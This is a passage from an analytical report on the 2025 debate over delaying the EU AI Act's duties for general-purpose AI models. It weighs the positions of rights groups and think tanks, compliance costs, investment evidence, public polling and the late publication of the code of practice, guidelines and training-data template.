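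The request for outside testing went further than Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say that someone else must do it. Meta was complaining at the time that the code went beyond the law, and this proposal gave that complaint some support. The signatories could reply that a company's tests of its own product are not state of the art.

The signatories also argued that weaker rules for model developers would shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and other small firms, the same companies that Schildt and his supporters had said the Act burdened. A company that builds a product on a poorly tested model has to find the model's faults itself, and it knows much less about the model than the developer does. This is a good answer to founders who build on other companies' models, but not to the few who train large models of their own.

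CADE and CAIDP disagree about who criticised the March draft of the code for making assessments of fundamental rights optional. CADE attributed the criticism to the letter's signatories. CAIDP described it as its own, and had complained to the AI Office that the same draft moved away from the "spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP is more likely to be right, since it signed the letter and knew its own position. If so, the letter was mainly about safety testing and supervision.

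### Think tanks on the code and the pause

Several think tanks worked closely on the rules for general-purpose AI models, but few said much in public about the pause. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, took the clearest position by signing the rights groups' letter of 9 July, which opposed any delay to the Act.

One of its staff, Amin Oueslati, had published *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* nine days earlier with Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official who had been responsible for fundamental rights (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They objected that the Commission had let a few American companies see the latest draft and discuss it in private meetings, although nearly 1,000 participants had worked on the code. They thought the Commission was wrong to treat these companies' signatures as the measure of success, because each company could then threaten not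 to sign unless the Commission weakened the text. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati did not discuss a pause.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission did not need companies to sign the code, because it could give the code general validity by itself, perhaps in a stricter version. Companies that refused to sign, they said, would have the extra work of showing that their own methods were as good. This was sound bargaining advice, and it also supports keeping the date, because a company loses little by refusing to sign if the duties behind the code are suspended.

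Some of their other claims went too far. They wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if the large companies stayed out and the Commission did not give the code general validity, but the Act allowed it to lay down common rules without requiring it to. They also predicted that American judges would treat a refusal to sign as negligence and award punitive damages. A court might consider the code as evidence of reasonable care, but punishing a company for not signing a voluntary foreign document would be a large step. Their historical examples were better. Google once said that it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Car makers have often protested against emission limits and then met them. Such cases are a reason to be sceptical when companies call a rule unworkable, though they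 don't prove that this one was workable.

Four other think tanks active on the model rules, SaferAI, the Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain and interface, did not sign the 9 July letter. SaferAI and the Centre for Future Generations do not appear to have taken a public position on the pause, though this does not mean they favoured one. Rights and consumer groups wrote the letter, and most of the organisations that signed it worked in the same fields.

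The Berlin-based think tank interface published an analysis of the code after OpenAI and Mistral had signed it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the code matters because it is tied to a law the EU can enforce, unlike the Seoul commitments or the G7's voluntary process for AI developers. Companies that choose another way to comply may face closer scrutiny, so most will probably use the code. If that argument is right, a pause in the summer of 2025 would have made the code another voluntary promise while the pause lasted.

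### The rights groups' letter of 9 July

Four organisations drafted the letter of 9 July, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). They were ECNL, which works on the legal protection of civil society; European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups; BEUC, the European consumer organisation; and CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology. They addressed it to Virkkunen and two other commissioners.

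Nine individual experts and 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Accounts of the letter give either 43 signatories, counting only the organisations, or 52, counting the experts too. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), the page that announced it, uses the combined figure. Kroet's figure of "over 50 organisations" is slightly wrong because it counts the individuals as organisations.

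The signatories opposed "any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act". They wanted the Commission to prove that any change in the package of digital-law changes it planned for later in the year was necessary. They saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was needed or would work, and asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before the Commission proposed anything. This was a fair demand, since the companies had offered little evidence that the Act was driving investment away. But it did not address the complaint about missing standards, because it was already clear without an impact assessment that they were missing.

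The delay to the sustainability laws had come with proposals to weaken those laws, and the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared the proposals. The groups also concluded from this that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could grow once lawmakers reopened it. Their fear was realistic, because the Champions wanted a pause partly so that the EU could change the rules.

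On the standards, they argued that companies had mainly caused the delay from which they were seeking relief. The letter cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on industry's influence over the standards. It gives no separate evidence that companies slowed the work down, and companies can dominate a committee without delaying its work.

The signatories also listed other missing protections. The Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, which gives civil society a formal role in implementing the Act. It had also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. The rights groups wanted the Commission to get ready faster, though a supporter of the pause could have cited the missing forum as further evidence that the EU was not ready.

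The letter did not mention the 2 August deadline or the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it referred to general-purpose AI models only when criticising the code. ECNL's Karolina Iwanska, commenting on the letter, described the Act as a law about "truly 'high-risk' AI" that can profoundly affect people's rights. The letter covered the model rules because it covered the whole Act, but its drafters had other parts in mind.

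### How the safety and rights positions compared

| Document | Rules that mattered most | View of the code | View of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' letter, 25 June (CADE) | Duties for models with systemic risk | Worth defending and strengthening | No position reported |
| Nemitz and Oueslati, 30 June | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Worth adopting even without signatures | No position |
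| Rights groups' letter, 9 July (EDRi) | The whole Act | Too heavily influenced by industry | Opposed to any delay |
| Caroli and Uuk, 10 July | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Weakened but ready to use | Opposed to changing the date, but content with a gentle start |

Both camps thought companies had too much influence over the code, a concern that IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* also reported. Caroli and Uuk objected that civil society had no equivalent of the providers' private workshops. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in June about conflicts of interest in the drafting. But safety advocates still wanted companies to use the weakened code, while the rights groups cited it in their letter as an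 example of industry already undermining the Act.

The safety camp and civil society groups judged the code of practice differently largely because of the risks it covered. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess the safety camp's main concerns, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or the loss of human control over it. The draft moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks that companies could choose to assess, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Civil society groups objected to this move in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

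Members of the European Parliament made a more legal argument in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They accused the drafters of confusing the question of whether a model falls under the stricter duties with the question of which harms its provider must then consider. In their view, a model's capabilities help to determine only whether the duties apply. They compared the Act with the EU's law on online platforms and argued that once a model is in the stricter class, its risks are significant because of its reach or effects, and the code should not narrow them further.

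The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports both sides. It includes harm to fundamental rights, but only from risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The drafters therefore had some reason to leave out harms that much weaker models can also cause, such as fake intimate images.

Not all of the rights groups rejected the final version of the code. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and signed the 9 July letter, gave it qualified approval in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The group had wanted the code to make AI-generated content easier to detect.

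Caroli and Uuk's argument left more room for compromise than the rights groups' did. It depended on facts about the model duties, such as how many companies they affect and how far those companies had already prepared, so it could justify keeping those duties on schedule while the high-risk rules waited for their standards. The rights groups objected to reopening the Act at all, so for them even that compromise would have been a defeat. This made their position harder to weaken through negotiation, but also harder to defend where companies lacked the standards they needed.

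Other supporters of the Act took positions between these. Zenner and Hallensleben warned that a "significant delay" would suggest the EU had lost confidence in its own ambitions. They admitted that the standards needed a lot of work and that member states were still struggling to staff their authorities, but did not think this justified abandoning the plan. Their concern for the EU's credibility applies to both sets of rules. It can also support a delay, because the EU would not look credible if it enforced rules before companies could find out how to follow them. Duball (2025) reported in *Navigate 2025* that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had welcomed the Act but still considered a delay acceptable.

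By the autumn the argument had moved to the high-risk rules. At a round table in September, some governments wanted to suspend those rules for a limited time because the standards were late. CDT Europe, which reported on the meeting, called stopping the clock a "vicious circle", according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Member states that expect a delay may put off appointing the authorities that will enforce the law, which would leave them less ready when the new date comes. This is a serious objection to postponing the high-risk rules, but a much weaker one to postponing the duties for general-purpose models, which do not depend on national authorities.

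In 2026, rights groups still held their position and cited the July letter in a new appeal, Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Russell and other researchers later signed a different letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

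## Would a delay have helped European companies, and would it have cost safety?

Delaying the duties for general-purpose AI models could directly help only the companies that have those duties, and very few have the stricter ones in Article 55. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) counted 11 providers worldwide with a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted these rules, runs the site, but the European Commission also expected the code's safety chapter to concern only a "small number" of providers. Most of the European companies that asked for a pause were far below the threshold.

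The group is growing because the threshold stays the same while developers train larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The number of companies will grow more slowly, since one developer can own several models. Still, a pause until August 2027 would have released more than 11 companies from the rules by the time it ended.

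The number of companies with basic duties under Article 53 is harder to estimate, because the compute threshold for those duties is only a guide. It must be well above 11, but it is a tiny fraction of the companies that use AI. The Commission also reduced the number without delaying the rules. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose from 10^22 operations, and the final guidelines in July raised the figure to 10^23. Companies that adapt someone else's model would mostly have avoided a provider's duties even under the April proposal, because no publicly available modification was large enough to make its developer a provider.

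### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for model developers. It assumes that a developer needs five extra full-time staff, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computing power. It adds the price of an external evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management, then compares the total with the cost of building the model, including the chips.

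| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The exact percentages are unreliable. The Future Society used the Parliament's draft of the Act, which the final version replaced, and left out the cost of respecting copyright reservations, reporting incidents and securing the model. It assumed that the developer buys its chips rather than renting them, which makes the investment look larger. It also wanted strict rules, and recommended them in the same paper. But even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be only about 2% of the investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations, so compliance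 costs were probably not a serious obstacle for the companies with the heaviest duties.

The Future Society's calculation fits smaller developers less well, because it assumed that every developer spends €41 million on wages, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. A European start-up spends far less, so any fixed cost is a larger share of its budget. But a developer whose model took less than 10^25 operations to train doesn't have to run safety evaluations. The Commission once estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk system costs €20,000 to €30,000. If documenting a small general-purpose model costs about the same, the paperwork would cost 1% to 1.6% as much as the hardware needed for 10^23 operations. This rough calculation leaves out the copyright policy, which may well cost more.

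*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces a much higher figure to Laurer and colleagues, who estimated in 2021 that the Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. In 2021 the Act was a proposal that contained no duties for general-purpose models, so the figure cannot measure the cost of those duties. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* also gives an estimate of €400,000 for some types of AI system. That estimate cannot measure the cost of those duties either, although *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies it to "systems and models" alike.

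Start-ups complained mostly about the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a statement from the European AI Forum, an association of AI start-ups, says that preparing for those rules can cost "tens of thousands of euros", but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. It also requests another 12 to 24 months for those rules.

There is no official figure for what a pause in the model duties would have saved. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (November 2025), the European Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. That total covers a package of changes, including changes to the rules on data and cookies, and the package did not change the date of the model duties.

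### What holds European companies back

For companies that only use AI, a pause would have mattered indirectly, by changing which models they could use. Developers might have released more models in Europe, or withdrawn fewer. At least one withdrawal is on record. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public pages of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the Act. In one discussion, the owners of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired them partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements and partly to tidy up their range. Both models dated from 2022, so users probably lost little.

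Surveys of businesses give more evidence of confusion than of cost. More than two-thirds of European businesses surveyed by Amazon Web Services said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act, according to a Reuters report carried by InnovationAus. Amazon sells AI services in Europe and has an interest in lighter rules, but the result is believable. However, it doesn't separate the duties for general-purpose models from the rules for high-risk systems, and most of the businesses can't have been subject to the model duties. They needed to be told that those duties didn't apply to them, and a pause would not have provided that guidance.

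Many companies also have more basic problems. Public First's *EU Business Polling 2025* (2025), a survey of 2,348 businesses in 15 countries for Google, found that 11% still did most tasks by hand or on paper. Another 21% had basic tools such as email but kept many manual processes. About a third of European businesses therefore need to digitise ordinary work before the rules for advanced models could make much difference to them. For AI companies, money is a more obvious constraint. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends a stronger capital base and more involvement by large corporations.

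The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the nearest precedent for judging whether the Act could still have frightened investors away. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of a working paper from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, charts monthly venture capital deals from 2014 to 2020. American investors' deals in American companies rose from about 200 a month to about 350, while their deals in EU companies fell from around 80 to 50. European investors cut back in both Europe and America, which a burden on European companies alone would not explain.

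The GDPR figures are a reason to take the investment argument seriously, but they are weak evidence about the model duties, because the GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data, while Articles 53 and 55 apply to a small group of developers. Research on start-ups and investment after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 has had mixed results. It is also limited as evidence about the model duties, because the proposal did not yet contain them.

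A two-year pause is also short by the standards of venture capital. Start-up investors expect to wait many years for a return, so in 2025 they would have taken account of duties due in 2027. The pause would have changed their calculations mainly if it looked like the first step towards repeal. Meta wanted repeal, but the founders who wrote in June denied wanting delay for its own sake.

### Whether a pause gives certainty

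CCIA Europe argued that a suspension would give "legal certainty to those developing and deploying AI" while standards were missing (Stieffatre, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). The association also cited the €3.4 trillion that the EU hopes to gain from AI, but that figure covers AI as a whole and does not measure what a pause would be worth.

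The argument about certainty was good for the high-risk rules. Standards were unlikely to be ready well before August 2026, and the European AI Forum cited earlier studies estimating that companies would need at least 12 months to implement them. A company in that position could not be confident of complying, however early it started. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, likewise predicted that a delay would give companies a clearer path to compliance but weaken the EU's influence on rules elsewhere.

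Within three weeks in July 2025, the Commission received the code for general-purpose models and published its guidelines. After that, a pause would have replaced a known date and text with a new date and a text that lawmakers might rewrite in the meantime. Companies would have had more time but less idea of what to prepare for. Many of them seem to have understood this. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, reports that stakeholders repeatedly stressed that simplification was often less about changing rules than about explaining how they apply. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also recommends more precise rules, which it distinguishes from deregulation.

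Keeping the date also left companies with some uncertainty. The law firm Slaughter and May observed after August 2026 that new guidelines, codes and consultations were still changing what companies had to do. A developer that arranged its compliance in the summer of 2025 may have had to revise it more than once. The companies had a point about changing requirements, but the requirements would have changed during a pause too.

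Caroli and Uuk argued the opposite, that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. Deadlines do seem to make companies prepare. King & Spalding noted in its *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) that organisations had stepped up their work on the Act in the months before August 2025. The firm sells compliance advice, so it was well placed to see this and had some reason to encourage it. If the Commission had announced a pause in June, much of that work would presumably have stopped.

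When the EU delayed sustainability reporting, companies that had already hired staff and consultants for their first reports had spent the money sooner than necessary. They didn't necessarily lose business to slower competitors, since a company may learn something useful from collecting the data.

If The Future Society's estimates are roughly right, an AI developer that prepared a model trained with 10^25 operations on time spent about €1 million of a €234 million investment on compliance. On those figures, losing the benefit of that spending for two years would have been a minor setback. Defenders of the schedule could not easily argue both that compliance was cheap and that a delay would seriously harm the companies that had paid for it. Their stronger argument was that a delay would have given companies less reason to believe in the next deadline.

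### Whether developers had cut back on safety

In their letter of 25 June, the experts claimed that major developers had "drastically scaled back" transparency and safety testing. CAIDP quoted this passage but gave no figures for it. To check the claim, one would want to know how long each developer tested successive models before release, what the tests covered, and whether safety reports came out with the models or weeks later.

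Outsiders depend on the developers for most of this information. When The Future Society estimated the cost of evaluations in 2023, it took some of its information on testing time and the number of risks examined from OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, a report on the model's behaviour and the company's tests that OpenAI had published voluntarily. If a developer stops publishing such reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether its testing has become worse or only less visible.

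Documentation on Hugging Face is easier to measure, and it is poor. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise several earlier studies. In one, Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. Liang and colleagues had found earlier that fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card. By September 2026 about 66% had one, counting cards that are nearly empty.

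These figures neither support nor refute the letter's claim. They show low standards across a very large and mixed population of models, with some improvement in the most basic respect. The letter was about a few major developers, several of which keep their most advanced models off the platform. Its signatories include people who know the field very well, which is a reason to take the claim seriously, but on this evidence "drastically" is still their judgement rather than a measured result.

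The duties had little visible effect on Hugging Face in their first year. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Most of these briefly stated who was responsible for compliance but did not explain how anyone had achieved it. Nine cards denied that the Act, or part of it, applied, and one of them mistook the 10^23 figure from the Commission's guidelines for a rule in the Act itself. Companies may comply without saying so in public, and many of the models are too small or too narrow to be covered.

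The only document that Article 53 requires developers to publish is the summary of training content. They must give the technical file to the AI Office on request. So if developers were becoming more secretive, keeping the August date would have done little to reverse that for researchers and journalists. But a pause would have left the AI Office without the right to request the technical file.

The two-year pause that the EU AI Champions Initiative wanted would have lasted until August 2027. In the first year, the loss to safety would have been modest in practice because the Commission could not yet investigate or fine, but developers would have had no legal duty to notify it of new models with systemic risk or to report serious incidents. The loss would have been greater in the second year, when the Commission could otherwise have investigated breaches of these duties for newly released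 models, and tens of further models were crossing the 10^25 threshold. A pause of that length would have changed nothing for models already on the market before August 2025.

During a pause, the public would have relied on the promises developers made in Seoul, on their own safety frameworks and perhaps on the code. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) described the code as the world's first major effort to make high-level ideas about AI safety concrete. Companies could still have followed it, and some probably would have. But a company under pressure to release a model could have dropped a test or delayed a report without breaking any law.

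The further voluntary practice fell short of Article 55, the more a delay would have saved companies and the more it would have reduced safety. A pause would have made little difference to a developer that already tested its models thoroughly, or to its users. A developer that had cut its testing to release models faster would have saved more, at greater risk to everyone else. It is therefore hard to defend a pause as both valuable to developers and harmless, at least for the safety duties. If companies already did most of what the code required, as the defenders claimed, a delay would have reduced safety less.

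### What the public wanted

Caroli and Uuk wrote that large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to implement the Act as planned. They probably meant a YouGov survey published a week before their article. People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025) gives the results. People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe, two campaign groups that want stricter control of technology companies, paid for the survey. YouGov questioned 2,070 people in France, 2,323 in Germany and 2,077 in Spain between 5 and 16 June 2025.

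About two-thirds said that Europe should enforce its laws on Big Tech companies even if this damaged relations with Donald Trump, and 13% to 14% said the opposite. The announcement discusses competition law and a possible break-up of Google's advertising business, but doesn't mention the AI Act or any date. If this is the survey Caroli and Uuk meant, they claimed far more than it shows. A person can want the EU to stand up to American companies and still think that a new law should wait for its guidance. Some respondents may also have been reacting to Trump himself, since 56% to 60% disapproved of technology executives' relations with him.

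The published results also vary with how people who had no opinion are counted. According to People vs Big Tech, 42% in France, 47% in Germany and 38% in Spain considered enforcement too relaxed. *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech* (Corlin, 2025) reported 63%, 59% and 49% from the same survey. The two sets of figures are consistent if Corlin's exclude the undecided, who would then be about a third of the French sample. Either way, fewer than one in ten thought enforcement too strict.

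Other polls come closer to the subject. In November 2023, when some governments were resisting binding rules for what were then called foundation models, YouGov surveyed just over 1,000 adults in each of France, Germany, Spain and Italy about such rules. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* reported decisive support for regulating the models and their creators. ControlAI published the poll as part of its campaign for such rules.

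In autumn 2025 YouGov surveyed people in seven EU countries. Its *European Political Monthly* reported that between 55% and 73% in each country considered it more important for governments to regulate AI effectively than to encourage its development. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that Spain had the highest figure and that only 11% to 20% in each country put development first. This is better evidence than the June survey, because no campaign group paid for it and the question was about AI. It supports the view that Europeans want AI rules that work, but people who want such rules could still accept a delay to get the standards right, or reject one because it leaves companies free in the meantime.

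Most people probably have no view on the timetable. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reported a finding from Germany's TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies and called for the Act's swift implementation.

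## Were the rules ready in August 2025, and did they apply on time?

The companies were right that the guidance for general-purpose AI models was late. Developers were waiting for the code of practice, the Commission's guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover, and a template for the public summary of training content. All three arrived in the 23 days before 2 August 2025. The template, the only one that providers must use, came last.

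### When the guidance arrived

Developers knew most about the code, because they had seen drafts. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy changes, the Commission published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Act required the final version by 2 May. The drafters gave participants an overview of the final text on 3 July. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the full text on 10 July, 69 days after the deadline.

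The guidelines followed on 18 July (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025) and the template on 24 July (European Commission, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). Providers could not rely on the code until the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed it as adequate. The two bodies published their assessment on 1 August, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

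| Document | Must providers use it? | Published | Days before 2 August | What developers had until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, overview for participants | No | 3 July | 30 | The third draft, from March |
| Code, full text | No | 10 July | 23 | The third draft and, for participants, the overview |
| Guidelines | No, but they guide enforcement | 18 July | 15 | A "preliminary approach" from April |
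| Template for the training summary | Yes | 24 July | 9 | Preliminary proposals from early 2025 |
| Assessment of the code as adequate | Needed before anyone can rely on the code | 1 August | 1 | Nothing |

Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary that follows the AI Office's template, so until the template existed they could not know exactly what to publish. Unlike with the code, they could not choose another method. Caroli and Uuk had replied to the founders that Articles 53 and 55 already fixed the duties and that the code was only an aid, but this does not apply to the template. On 10 July Caroli and Uuk wrote that the compliance tools were ready, but the template was still two weeks away. Luca Bertuzzi of MLex told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that officials had hinted it might not appear by 2 August.

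The template asks for details that a provider may not have recorded. A provider that collected text from the internet has to name the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) it used and say when they ran. It also has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much material they supplied. Small and medium-sized firms have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also state whether it trained the model on its users' data. It has to publish all this by the day the model goes on the EU market. Because 2 August was a Saturday, a provider that planned to release a model on the following Monday had six working days with the final template.

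Developers had some warning. Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template* found that the final template largely kept the structure proposed at the start of the year, although the firm thought the Commission had left publication "pretty late". A company that had begun collecting the information in the spring would have had most of what it needed. The deadline also depended on when a developer released a new model, so a developer with nothing to release until October had two more months.

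The late guidelines probably did less harm. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission never published a draft of them, only the preliminary approach in its April consultation. They mattered most to companies that adapt other firms' models, and Bertuzzi thought there could be thousands of these companies. But the final compute threshold was higher than the one proposed in April, so companies surprised by the guidelines in July usually found that they had fewer duties than they had feared.

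### Why the code was late, and what it lost

Caroli and Uuk blamed the delay partly on criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They wrote that the drafters and the AI Office had spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns. If they were right, some of the companies calling for a pause had helped cause the delay they were complaining about. That would weaken Meta's complaint, but not that of a start-up that took no part in the drafting and waited just as long.

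Another cause was the scale of the drafting. The European Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, and thirteen independent experts had to take all of this into account in their drafts. Bertuzzi considered the Act's deadlines unrealistic from the start. He said members of the European Parliament had pushed for a tight timetable, while the Commission was used to the slower pace of competition cases. By July 2025, the Commission had been looking for a manager for its AI safety unit for almost a year.

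Critics thought the code had become weaker with each version. In March, the drafters dropped the second draft's key performance indicators, which outsiders could use to check whether a company had kept a commitment. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces their explanation that they had sharpened the commitments on reporting instead. The March draft also made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the seven members of Parliament who objected to this had all negotiated the Act, so they had some authority on what it was meant to cover.

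Jahangir noted that after the final version appeared, members of Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency provisions and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks. The experts who wrote to von der Leyen on 25 June also got less than they wanted. They had asked for compulsory testing by outsiders, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the final text may require outside evaluators when a model poses a greater risk than those already on the EU market. Developers of models that are no riskier can presumably do their own testing. The experts had also asked for an emergency procedure for updating the code. The Commission promised to review it at least every two years, which is slow for a technology that changes monthly, though it can update the code sooner.

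These concessions did not win over all the companies. Bertuzzi found model providers "really not happy" and civil society "mildly happy". Marcelin and Apraxine reported that some large technology companies still complained that the code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired the Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted the code as a compromise and a "first layer of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

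Both sides' complaints can be right. A code can be less demanding than its March draft and still include measures that the Act does not mention, such as outside evaluators. The removals did not change the legal duties, but they made it harder to tell from the code alone whether a company was doing enough.

### How much developers were already doing

Caroli and Uuk argued that the code's delay mattered less to companies that already followed the practices it set out. They cited the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum's remark that the code largely matched industry practice. Their argument is fairly convincing for the code's safety chapter.

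Developers promised in Seoul in May 2024 to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached one, and publish all this in a safety framework. The code's safety chapter follows much the same sequence. As summarised by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, a provider writes a framework, identifies and analyses each model's risks, and decides whether they are acceptable before going ahead. If they are not, it has to add safeguards. The Center concluded that the code turned some existing practices, such as safety frameworks and system cards, into formal requirements.

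The code adds several things to the voluntary practice:

- The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks were severe. The code singles out four for special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.
- Under the Seoul commitments, companies only had to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. The code sometimes requires outside evaluators.
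- The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the first report is due within days. The Seoul commitments had no such deadlines and no regulator to receive the reports.

A developer with a published framework therefore had to extend a programme it already ran. A few weeks may be enough for some additions, such as naming a person to report incidents, but others take longer. The Commission said signatories might need time to carry out some measures, and gave cybersecurity as an example.

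The Frontier Model Forum's remark is weaker evidence than the comparison of the texts, because it predates the third draft and the final version. Those versions mostly eased the code's demands, so the remark may still have been roughly true in July. But "largely" allows for exceptions, which could include the measures that companies found difficult.

Some parts of the final code were also hard to interpret, even for a well-prepared company. Under Commitment 8, a provider must decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses how to read this commitment and what companies should do first, and includes a detailed checklist. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code. It compares the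 commitment's measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, which suggests that AI companies could not simply copy one another here.

The training summary required the biggest change from existing practice, and the document covering it was the last to arrive. Slaughter and May observed that developers had become increasingly reluctant to disclose their data. This is the best case for a delay that the evidence supports, but it would justify only a few extra months for the summary, and nobody asked for that in the public appeals.

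### The refusal of 4 July and what softened it

The Commission rejected a pause before any of the missing documents had appeared. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that the Parliament and the Council had set the deadlines in the Act, and the Commission had to enforce the law as adopted.

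This explained why companies had to meet the August date, but not why the Commission would not propose a different one. Regnier's answer also covered the high-risk rules due in August 2026, yet four months later the Commission proposed postponing them. Even that day, its position was less firm than he made it sound. A journalist reminded him that Henna Virkkunen had said earlier in the week that she would decide the following month whether to stop the clock, and he did not dispute this. IAPP reported that another spokesperson had told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later in the year. By then it was too late to change the law before the model duties applied, so the refusal was final for those duties.

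Regnier instead offered to discuss with companies when the code would be "implemented", and said that the Commission was considering the end of 2025. Chee (2025) had reported the same idea for Reuters the day before. When a journalist asked what it meant to implement a voluntary code, Regnier replied that the date from which signatories committed themselves to it was open to discussion.

The Commission did not keep to that date. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) stated that commitments under the code would become relevant for judging compliance on 2 August 2025. Instead of a later start, it promised to assume good faith on the part of signatories for seven months longer, until August 2026. Until then, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the code, the AI Office would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act" if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

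The Commission was a little more careful in its instructions for signing the code, where it wrote that it would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It explained this leniency by saying that it had published the code only on 10 July and that companies might need time, an official admission of the campaigners' main complaint.

Bertuzzi said the Commission first offered the grace period in private meetings with model providers, and acknowledged it after the press found out. Regnier's "no grace period" was therefore accurate about the law but misleading about how the Commission intended to apply it. Developers that had attended those meetings could plan for the summer with more confidence than those that had only heard the press briefing.

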